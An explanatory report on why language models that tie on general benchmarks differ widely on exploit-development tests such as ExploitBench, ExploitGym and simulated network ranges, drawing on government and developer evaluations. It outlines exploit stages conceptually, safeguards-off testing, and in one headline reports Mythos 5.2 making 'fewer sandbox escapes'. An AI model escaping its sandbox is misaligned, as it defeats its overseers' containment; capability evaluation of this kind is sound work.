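# Why language models with similar benchmark scores differ on security tasks, and how fine-tuning data and distillation shape the difference

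## Security tasks, general benchmarks and the stages of training

A large language model is a program that developers train first to predict text and then to answer questions, write software and operate a computer. Developers and outside testers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. The best-known benchmarks cover science, mathematics and programming. A newer group covers computer security, which includes finding flaws in software, repairing them, and working out what an attacker could do with them. A model's rank on coding benchmarks can be a very poor predictor of its rank on security benchmarks, even though security work involves a lot of programming.

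The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, a month after the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical work at a computer's command line, Kimi K3 scores 88.3 and Fable 5 scores 88.0. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, they score 32.2 and 78.0 respectively. Both pairs of scores come from *GLM-5.3*, the model card (a developer's data sheet) that Z.ai, another Chinese company, published for its own model. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes that test AI models, also measured 32% for Kimi K3, so the low score is not an artefact of Z.ai's testing.

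Anthropic's system card reports the score of 78.0 for Claude Mythos 5 with its safeguards off. Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names. Mythos 5 is available to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers with some safeguards lifted, while Claude Fable 5 is available to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes how Fable 5 hands certain security requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. The filter that does this is a system-level safeguard, meaning that it sits outside the model and blocks or reroutes requests. With Fable 5's safeguards on, it flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench attempts, so a member of the public would see something close to Opus 4.8's score of 40. The gap that needs explaining is the one between the underlying models, which scored 32 and 78.

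### General tests

GPQA Diamond is the least like security work. It consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the Diamond set contains only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

In SWE-Bench Verified, a model receives a real code repository and a description of a reported problem, and has to change the code to fix it. CAISI runs 489 of these problems, from 12 popular repositories, and reports the percentage of relevant test cases that the changed code passes.

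DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve, consists of longer programming tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts 113 tasks across 91 repositories in five programming languages. Datacurve wrote them from scratch and never contributed the solutions back to the projects, so models are less likely to have seen the answers during training. A hand-written program checks how the finished software behaves, and the score is the share of attempts that pass over four runs of all the tasks.

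Terminal-Bench is broader, with 89 tasks that include compiling code, training models and configuring systems. Each task runs in an isolated software environment, and automatic tests check whether it was completed. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists security among the benchmark's subject areas, along with scientific computing, software engineering, machine learning, system administration and data science. Because security is only one of these areas, a model can score very well overall without doing well on the security tasks. The Terminal-Bench team (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1, and after the repairs every task was solved by at least one tested model.

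A Terminal-Bench score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, instructions, memory and limits. Buchanan, Linderman and Re's *Benchmarks as Software* found that changing only the harness around the OpenAI model lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 percentage points. Most of the drop came from time limits, since allowing more time per task closed the gap. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports the model's Terminal-Bench result from the company's own harness and competing models' best results across harnesses. A difference of 0.3 points under those conditions is too small to show which model is better.

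### Kinds of security work and how testers score them

Some security tests consist of questions that measure a model's knowledge of security. The model might have to name the type of flaw in a fragment of code or choose the right defence from four options, and its answers are scored against an answer key. In the other tests, the model works as an agent, issuing commands, reading the results and deciding what to try next.

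Vulnerability discovery means finding software flaws that an attacker could exploit. The usual evidence is a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw, often by crashing the program. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 known flaws from 188 open-source projects. In its main task, the model gets the code from before the repair and a short description of the flaw, and must write an input that triggers it. The attempt succeeds if the input crashes the old version but not the repaired one. The score is the percentage of flaws that the model reproduces this way.

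It is debatable whether CyberGym's main task measures vulnerability discovery, because the description gives the model the approximate location and cause of the flaw. Anthropic calls the task "targeted vulnerability reproduction", while Z.ai reports its own CyberGym result under vulnerability discovery. CyberGym also has an open-ended setting, level 0, in which the model gets the code but no description, but the scores that developers publish side by side generally come from the main task. Reproduction is still difficult. Wang and colleagues cite a survey in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report.

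Capture-the-flag tasks come from competitions in which an organiser plants a weakness in a small system, and whoever exploits it can read a hidden string, the flag. Each challenge therefore has an intended solution, which ordinary software does not. *NYU CTF Bench* (2024) traces these contests to the DEFCON hacker conference in 1993 and lists their usual subjects: cryptography, forensics, attacks on compiled programs, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and attacks on websites. A competition typically lasts a day or two and its servers then disappear, so Gupta, Gabani and colleagues set out to preserve old challenges in working order in *CTF Archive* (2025). CAISI built its CTF-Archive benchmark from 285 difficult challenges on pwn.college, the Arizona State University platform that hosts the archive, and scores each model by the percentage it solves.

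*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that a proof of concept shows only that a flaw is reachable or reproducible, not whether an attacker could do harm with it. To develop an exploit, the attacker turns the flaw into a primitive, a small reusable capability such as reading or writing memory at a chosen place, and then combines primitives to control the program. The most severe result is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. Modern software has defences at several points in this process, and an exploit has to get past each of them.

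Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, measure how far along the route a model gets. Their 41 tasks are known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, with V8's normal defences switched on. The model receives the flawed engine together with the patch that repaired it. It has 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one use of a tool. A program, with no human or AI judge involved, then checks for 16 capability flags in five tiers:

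| Tier | What the model has to demonstrate | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | It reaches the flawed code | 2 |
| 4 | It triggers the flaw | 3 |
| 3 | It builds primitives inside V8's sandbox, the walled-off memory that holds a web page's objects | 4 |
| 2 | It locates, reads or writes memory outside the sandbox | 5 |
| 1 | It takes control of the program, up to arbitrary code execution | 2 |

The percentage that testers quote is the share of flags a model captures, averaged over the 41 flaws. It is not the share of flaws that the model exploits, and this matters for reading the opening figures. Tiers 5 and 4 together hold 5 of the 16 flags, or 31%. A model that triggered every flaw in every way the grader checks, and then built nothing, would score about what Kimi K3 scored. Adding all of tier 3 brings the total to 56%, so nobody reaches 78 without getting out of the sandbox on a good number of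 flaws. (Actual results are messier than this. A model may fail to trigger some flaws and go further on others.)

Testers also combine repeated attempts in different ways. Mythos 5 scored 78% on ExploitBench when a flag counted if the model captured it in any of three attempts, but it averaged 10.75 flags, or 67%, in a single attempt. Epoch AI's chart uses the single-attempt average, so one model can have two quite different ExploitBench percentages that are both correct.

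*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives no credit for partial progress. The benchmark has 898 tasks: 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model starts with an input that already triggers the flaw, and by default it does not see the patch. To succeed, it must retrieve a hidden string that only code with illegitimate privileges can read. A second AI agent then reviews the record to check that the model used the intended flaw and not an easier one. The score is the number of successes, usually within two hours, and the main results come from runs with the standard defences switched off. An ExploitGym count and an ExploitBench percentage therefore measure different achievements, even on V8.

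A real intrusion involves more than one program. Cyber ranges are simulated networks on which an agent attempts a multi-step attack, moving from machine to machine. "The Last Ones", which UK AISI / CAISI used on Kimi K3, has 32 steps across 4 subnets and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The testers report the average step a model reaches and how many of its attempts, typically ten, complete the attack. The agent begins with access to the network. Nobody defends it, setting off an alarm carries no penalty, and the designers placed a path for the attacker to find. A success therefore shows only that the model can attack a small, poorly defended network.

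Defenders need many of the same skills and some others. Triage means deciding which reported flaws are real, which are dangerous, and which to repair first. Patching means changing the code so that the flaw disappears and the program still works. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests discovery, proof of concept and patching as one continuous job on 920 flaws from 139 projects. Exploit development also helps defenders judge how severe a flaw is and which patches are urgent, as Wang and colleagues point out in the ExploitGym paper.

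### How a model acquires a skill

Training has two broad phases, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of text and code. The result is a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions or carry out tasks. All later training is post-training. Moonshot AI released the base and post-trained versions of an earlier open-weight model (one that anyone can download, run and modify) separately, alongside its *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). A model that sees thousands of bug reports and their patches during pretraining learns what common security flaws look like.

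Post-training consists mainly of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to reproduce example answers. For example, a set of flawed functions paired with their corrected versions would teach it to write patches. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The CyberGym check provides a suitable score because a program can automatically test whether an input crashes the old version of the software but not the repaired one. If none of the model's attempts ever scores, though, training has no successful attempts to reinforce.

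Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. For example, a developer could collect a strong model's solutions to capture-the-flag puzzles and train a weaker model to reproduce them. The solutions may include reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. This form of distillation is supervised fine-tuning on examples written by a model. Some developers try to prevent others from distilling their models. Axios reports that Fable 5 redirects certain distillation requests to Opus 4.8, as it does with security requests.

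A model can acquire a specialised skill at any of these stages. Pretraining supplies background knowledge and occasionally some worked examples. Fine-tuning on solutions written by people or models can only teach the procedures those solutions contain. Reinforcement learning lets the model practise, including recovering from failed attempts, which polished example answers tend to leave out. Post-training is also when developers usually teach a model to refuse requests, and a refusal can hide a skill the model has.

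Z.ai's two most recent models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, share a base model, but GLM-5.3 more than doubles its predecessor's results on exploitation benchmarks. The gain therefore came from post-training, although the shared base may well have been necessary for it. Z.ai calls the new exploit development ability emergent and reports that it developed faster than expected. The model card does not separate the effects of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation.

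## Models level on general tests and far apart on exploit development

CAISI ran all the models in the same basic harness for its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, which makes their scores easier to compare. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to make sure that a faulty set-up was not holding the model back. It ran the American models with their system-level safeguards off. Two of these, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview (the predecessor of Mythos 5), came out in April 2026. The scores below are percentages, and the ± figures are standard errors.

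| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100.0 | 99.5 ± 0.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing code) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| PortBench (translating programs) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
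| CTF-Archive (security puzzles) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| ExploitBench (browser exploits) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |

GLM-5.2, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview score within two points of each other on GPQA Diamond, a gap of about one standard error, which is too small to rank them. On ExploitBench, however, Opus 4.8 captures 1.8 times as many flags as GLM-5.2, and Mythos Preview captures 2.7 times as many.

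Even two security tests can rank the same models differently. GPT-5.5 scores 4.9 points higher than Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive and 16.5 points lower on ExploitBench. The CTF-Archive gap is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. The ExploitBench gap is too large for that, although the standard errors on that test look too small. They match what one gets by treating every flag in three attempts at every flaw as an independent trial, but the flags are not independent, because a model that never triggers a flaw will also miss the later flags. Even if the true standard errors were three times as large, Mythos Preview would still be clearly ahead.

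The models have similar scores in the science and mathematics rows, but not in all the programming rows. PortBench is a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a command-line program in a different programming language and hidden tests check the result. GLM-5.2 scores about half as high as Mythos Preview there, so models with similar GPQA scores can also differ on work other than exploit development.

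PortBench still predicts ExploitBench results poorly. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are 2 points apart on PortBench but 16.5 apart on ExploitBench. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are 17 points apart on PortBench but less than 3 apart on ExploitBench.

### The same gap in months

Another way to measure a gap in scores is to count the months between a model's release and the release of the older leading model it matches. CAISI combined results from many tests and found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In security, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind overall but only about four months behind in security.

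In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar figure with different tests, a set of 70 narrow tasks covering skills such as reverse engineering, cryptography and attacks on websites. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the eight hardest require a specialist with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier.

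The lag was greater on longer attacks. AISI ran GLM-5.2 ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with a 32-step attack. The model matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has few simulated networks like this one. It also cannot tell whether the model stalled because it lacked a security skill or because it lost track of a long task.

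A lag of four to seven months is consistent with a 2.7-fold difference on ExploitBench because the best models improved very unevenly. According to AISI, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in security ability since its testing began in 2023. GLM-5.2 had caught up with February's leading models, but the April models were far ahead of those. AISI declines to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the April jump on the same schedule. In 2025 it had measured lags of six to ten months.

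### How far Kimi K3 gets

Kimi K3 was the next open-weight model to take the lead. It beat GLM-5.2 on both tests used in the joint British and American assessment, scoring 32% to 24% on ExploitBench and reaching step 17 on average, compared with step 11, on "The Last Ones". The leading American models were much further ahead.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
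| Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed "The Last Ones", out of 10 | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two most reliable |

*China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench. The assessors did not name the models included in that average.

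All of Kimi K3's 32% comes from partial progress. It never gained full control of the browser engine in 41 tries, while the leading models did so on about half of the flaws. If these flaws are a fair sample, Kimi K3's true success rate could still be as high as about 7%.

Kimi K3 comes much closer on the simulated network. On average it gets 60% as far as the American models, and one of its ten attempts completed the whole attack. Mythos Preview had become the first model to do that only three months earlier, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Kimi K3 therefore looks a little behind the leaders on "The Last Ones" but completely incapable on arbitrary code execution.

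UK AISI and CAISI call the assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot AI hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests they could run, so they estimated its overall security ability from ExploitBench alone, which covers 41 flaws in a single piece of software. The estimate therefore has a much wider margin of error than those for the other models.

Irregular, a security testing company, found something similar on other tasks. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks across several systems and recovered from failed approaches. GLM-5.2 had often managed the early stages of the same scenarios but had solved none of them. On FrontierCyber, a much harder set, Kimi K3 made progress but had no verified solves. It showed real skill in vulnerability research but, like GLM-5.2 in Irregular's earlier findings, did not carry the work through to a demonstrated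 security impact.

### Near-ties on CyberGym, several-fold gaps on ExploitGym

Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3, published in August 2026, gives a wider comparison, with scores for the same models on general programming tests, CyberGym and both exploitation benchmarks. The ExploitGym columns below are counts of successful exploits within two and six hours, out of the 869 tasks Z.ai used. The other columns are percentages. GPT-5.6 Sol is an OpenAI model.

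| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym, 2 h | ExploitGym, 6 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8 | 72.7 | 83.6 | 76.5 | 216 | 293 |
| Fable 5 / Mythos 5 | 88.0 | 69.7 | 83.8 | 78.0 | 181 | 247 |
| GLM-5.3 | 88.2 | 66.9 | 84.5 | 54.4 | 105 | 130 |
| Opus 4.8 | 85.0 | 58.0 | 78.1 | 40.0 | 80 | 120 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3 | 67.5 | 80.0 | 32.2 | 36 | 70 |
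| GLM-5.2 | 81.0 | 46.2 | 77.2 | 24.4 | 29 | 39 |

(The ExploitGym counts in the second row, like the ExploitBench score, belong to Mythos 5. The 247 successes are 28.4% of 869, the same figure that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes to Mythos.)

CyberGym is a security test, but the models' scores on it are all within about 7 points of each other. In two hours on ExploitGym, the best model succeeds more than seven times as often as the worst. Qwen3.8-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scores 78.5 on CyberGym, slightly above Opus 4.8, but it produces 14 exploits in two hours on ExploitGym, compared with 80 for Opus 4.8.

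So even within security work, models that are almost equally good at reproducing a crash from a description of the flaw can differ widely in how well they turn a crash into control of the program.

Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 even swap places. Kimi K3 is ahead on Terminal-Bench, on CyberGym, and by 9.5 points on DeepSWE, where no model is close to the maximum. Opus 4.8 is ahead on both exploitation benchmarks, with more than twice as many ExploitGym successes in two hours. If every test measured one underlying ability and some of them were just too easy, the differences between these two models might shrink, but they should not change direction. (Whether saturation explains the rest of the gap is a separate matter, and it calls for comparing differences in log-odds.)

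The table is also evidence against explaining the gap as a difference between American and Chinese companies, or between closed and open-weight models. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are both Chinese and open-weight, and they differ by 0.1 points on Terminal-Bench and 0.6 on DeepSWE. But GLM-5.3 scores 22 points higher on ExploitBench and has almost three times as many ExploitGym successes in two hours.

Some of that last difference comes from speed. Z.ai calculated the time limits from each model's usual output speed, using 115 tokens (word fragments) per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. Excluding the time spent running tools, Kimi K3 writes about as much in six hours as GLM-5.3 does in two. Comparing Kimi K3's six-hour result of 70 with GLM-5.3's two-hour result of 105 reduces the gap from threefold to 1.5-fold. But Kimi K3 is also well behind on ExploitBench, which limits the number of turns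 instead of the time.

How GLM-5.3 compares with other models depends heavily on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) correctly reports that it beat the leading American models on CyberGym and trailed only them on ExploitBench, but on ExploitBench it scored 54 against their 77 or so. On ExploitGym, it has about half as many two-hour successes as GPT-5.6 Sol. In KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense*, Z.ai acknowledges that the model is better at reviewing code and at finding and verifying flaws than at deeper exploitation.

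The ExploitBench scores in Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* are close to those from other organizations, though a developer's own comparison table deserves some suspicion, especially when the developer runs its own model and takes rivals' scores from elsewhere. *GLM-5.3* lists 24.4 for GLM-5.2, 40.0 for Opus 4.8 and 76.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. CAISI measured 21.4 for GLM-5.2 and 38.1 for Opus 4.8, and OpenAI reports 78.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These differences of two or three points are small next to the gaps of twenty or forty between models.

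### Models released since August 2026

The pattern holds among newer models with published exploitation scores, although the individual tests are becoming less useful. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The ExploitGym score below for Fable 5.1 comes from Mythos 5.1, a less restricted version of the model. All the scores are percentages except the Intelligence Index, a composite score from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

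| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 94.6 | 96.0 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| DeepSWE | 72.7 | 74.1 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
| Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 | 63.1 | 65.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3 | 57.9 | 52.6 | 55.8 |
| ExploitBench | 78.5 | 100.0 | 70 | – |
| ExploitGym | 30.3 | 42.4 | 22.0 | 30.4 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra score within 1.5 points of each other in the first three rows, but GPT-6 Astra succeeds on 40% more ExploitGym tasks and captures every flag in ExploitBench. It is also far ahead on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so a hard enough general test can show a difference that easier ones don't, as with PortBench.

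The perfect score raised a doubt about ExploitBench, because the flaws it uses are public and a model's training data may have included descriptions of them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a replacement built from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently, between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on this test and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. The 300-turn limit accounts for part of that sevenfold gap, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. GPT-6 Astra's score is still more than three times as high, though the exact ratio is uncertain with only 20 flaws.

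The new test gives credit only for arbitrary code execution, not for the steps toward it, and OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow arbitrary code execution at all. The fall from 100% to 39% therefore doesn't measure how much GPT-6 Astra's earlier score depended on having seen the old flaws.

The reversal between Kimi K3 and Opus 4.8 also appears between Anthropic's two models. Opus 5 ties Fable 5.1 on GPQA Diamond and leads it by 6 points on DeepSWE, but trails Mythos 5.1 by 8 points on ExploitGym. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the security tests in the document, including ExploitBench. Mythos 5.1 is a version of the model with the highest Intelligence Index of the four, yet it trails GPT-6 Astra by 12 points on ExploitGym.

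AISI tested the models on a network attack in Zero Energy, a cyber range it built with stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted route for the attacker. AISI found that, with safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra solved the range in every completed run, as did GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, although it is nearly level with GPT-6 Astra on GPQA Diamond and DeepSWE.

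Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the quickest taking 5 hours and 18 minutes. It also notes that a set-up error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. Because the attempts measured a whole intrusion, they do not show how much of GPT-6.2 Astra's advantage comes from exploit development.

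Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in the same month and again share one underlying model. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 better at discovering vulnerabilities. Given the CyberGym and ExploitGym results, this is weak evidence that it is also better at developing exploits.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI released in October 2026, may be the most extreme case. According to the announcement on Kimi's website, it scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%) and ahead of GPT-6 Astra (58.2%). AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI also deliberately reduced the model's offensive security abilities. If that worked, the model's strong result on general command-line work does not indicate how well it can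 develop an exploit.

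## How much of the gap comes from saturated tests

Two models can tie on a test because it is too easy for both, even if one is more capable. Epoch AI finds that AI benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that most strong models score near the maximum. GPQA Diamond is saturated, but until recently ExploitBench was not. A large difference in general ability could therefore barely show on GPQA Diamond and be obvious on ExploitBench, even if neither model were unusually good or bad at security.

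If test saturation were the whole explanation, we could use item response theory to predict the gap between two models on one test from their gap on another.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Psychologists developed item response theory to work out, from a set of exam results, how able each student is and how difficult each question is. CAISI applies the simplest version to language models. Each model has a single ability, each task has a single difficulty, and the probability p that the model completes the task depends only on the difference between them:

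p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(ability − difficulty) / 400))

When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. Every extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model 400 points above a task's difficulty has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. (Chess ratings use the same formula, with the opponent's rating in place of the difficulty.)

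The method estimates abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best reproduce the whole table of results. A task that only strong models complete therefore gets a high difficulty, and a model that completes such tasks gets a high ability. The models do not all need to take the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough. CAISI fitted its overall scale to 15 benchmarks and 35 models. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on only some of the CTF-Archive puzzles and used the method to estimate from those results that the model would solve 32% of the full set.

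Suppose two models are 400 points apart in ability and neither has a speciality. Of the two tests below, the easy one is 800 points under the weaker model's ability, and the hard one is 400 points above the weaker model's ability.

| Test | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Hard | 9% | 50% |

On an easy test of 100 questions, the two models would differ by about one question, a gap that could easily disappear by chance. On the hard test, the stronger model succeeds more than five times as often. The difference in ability is the same in both rows, but someone who saw only these four percentages might conclude that the models were equal in general and that the stronger one had a special talent for whatever the hard test covered.

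Converting each score to log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), undoes the compression of differences near 0% and 100%. The 400-point difference becomes 2.3 in log-odds on both tests. A gap of 1 in log-odds means that one model's odds of success are 2.7 times the other's, and a gap of 2 means 7.4 times. If a single ability determined every score, two models would be about the same distance apart in log-odds on every test.

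### GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview

This calculation uses CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and Claude Mythos Preview because CAISI ran both models itself. Mythos Preview scores higher in every comparison below, and the margins of error are based on CAISI's standard errors.

| Test | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 0.2 ± 0.4 |
| FrontierScience (science olympiad problems) | 0.5 ± 0.3 |
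| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing code) | 1.0 ± 0.2 |
| CTF-Archive (security puzzles) | 1.1 ± 0.2 |
| ExploitBench (browser exploits) | 1.6 ± 0.1 |
| PortBench (translating programs) | 1.7 ± 0.2 |

The gap on ExploitBench is about as large as the gap on PortBench, which doesn't test security. The two figures differ by less than their margins of error, and the true margin for ExploitBench is probably wider than 0.1 because its flags depend on one another. On CTF-Archive, the other security test, the gap is smaller than on PortBench. These results therefore give no reason to think that GLM-5.2 is worse at security than at other difficult software work, although comparing ExploitBench only with GPQA would suggest that it is.

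But they don't show that saturation explains the near-tie on GPQA. If Mythos Preview also led by 1.6 in log-odds on GPQA, its score of 92.9% would imply about 73% for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 actually scored 91.4%, which is much too high to be explained by chance.

One reason could be that GPQA has a ceiling below 100%, since no model can reliably get a question right if its answer key is wrong. The ceiling can't be very low, because GPT-6 Astra scores 96.0%. Treating 96% as the maximum would only widen the gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview from 0.2 to 0.4.

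The mix of questions could matter more. Suppose half the questions on a test are so easy that both models in the earlier example always get them right, and the other half are like the hard test. The models would score 55% and 75%, a gap of 0.9 in log-odds instead of 2.3. So a test can understate a difference even when the scores are far from 100%, and converting them to log-odds doesn't fix this. Correcting for it would require the models' results on individual questions.

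GLM-5.2 may also be better at science than at programming, relative to Mythos Preview. Their FrontierScience scores support this. The models score 74.5% and 83.0%, so neither is close to the maximum, yet the gap is less than a third of the one on PortBench. For this pair, saturation hides some of the difference on GPQA, and GLM-5.2's relative strength in science probably explains some of the rest. The results can be explained without assuming a special weakness in security.

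### Kimi K3 and Fable 5

The result is very different for Kimi K3 and the model that Anthropic sells as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They score 67.5% and 69.7% on DeepSWE, a gap of 0.1 in log-odds. Both models fail about three attempts in ten, so saturation cannot be hiding much of a difference between them. The gap on ExploitBench is 2.0. If Kimi K3 were that far behind on DeepSWE too, it would score about 24% there.

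Chance doesn't explain the contrast either. DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, but even if the four runs of each task are treated as a single observation, the true gap there is unlikely to exceed about 0.7. The deficit is specific to exploits, not to security tasks in general. On CyberGym, where the models reproduce known flaws from a description, the gap is less than 0.3.

These figures are approximate because ExploitBench gives partial credit, while the formula describes tasks that a model either completes or fails. The log-odds of a share of flags are therefore not the log-odds of producing an exploit. PortBench also gives partial credit, since its score is the share of hidden test cases that the translated program passes. This makes it reasonable to compare the two benchmarks for GLM-5.2, but partial credit may distort the scale by different amounts on each.

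Results for Kimi K3 are similar on tests without partial credit. It had 36 successes in two-hour runs on ExploitGym, compared with 181 for Mythos 5, a gap of 1.8 in log-odds. Its gap to the leading American models on arbitrary code execution can't be calculated, because Kimi K3 never succeeded and the log-odds of zero are minus infinity. If its true success rate were 7%, the highest plausible figure, it would be 2.5 behind.

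The size of the gap also depends on how many attempts each model had. If Kimi K3's 32% came from single attempts, the fair comparison would be with Mythos 5's single-attempt average of 67%, and the gap would fall from 2.0 to 1.5, which is still far larger than the gap on DeepSWE.

A more serious doubt is that Kimi K3 could be worse at unfamiliar programming work than its DeepSWE score suggests. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune their models to well-known benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. GLM-5.2 may be an example. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written itself. The same could be true of Kimi K3 even though DeepSWE's solutions are unpublished, because a developer can still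 train a model on similar tasks.

An inflated DeepSWE score could account for part of the contrast, but hardly all of it. The contrast would disappear only if Kimi K3's real ability corresponded to a DeepSWE score of 24%, or 35% using the smaller ExploitBench gap. Nothing in the published results suggests that much inflation. A PortBench score for Kimi K3 would be very useful because it would show how the model does on software work its developer had never seen.

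GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview show a milder case of the same pattern, with gaps of 0.1 on PortBench and 0.7 on ExploitBench. Both are American models and CAISI tested them in the same way, so neither a Chinese developer's choices nor a mismatch between harnesses can explain the pattern. The difference between the two gaps is small enough that chance could account for much of it.

### The general factor across benchmarks

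Two pairs of models are too few to show how common such specialities are. Researchers who compare many models on many tests mostly find that models that do well on one test also do well on the others.

Epoch AI measured how similarly benchmarks rank models, using rank correlations, which are 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation across 17 benchmarks was 0.73. It was only slightly higher for two tests of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests (0.79), than for tests of different kinds (0.68).

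But these correlations partly reflect the passage of time. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between tests whose results cover a long period. Practically every test ranks a 2026 model above a 2023 one, but that doesn't help someone choose between two models from the same summer. The correlation among models of similar age could be a good deal lower.

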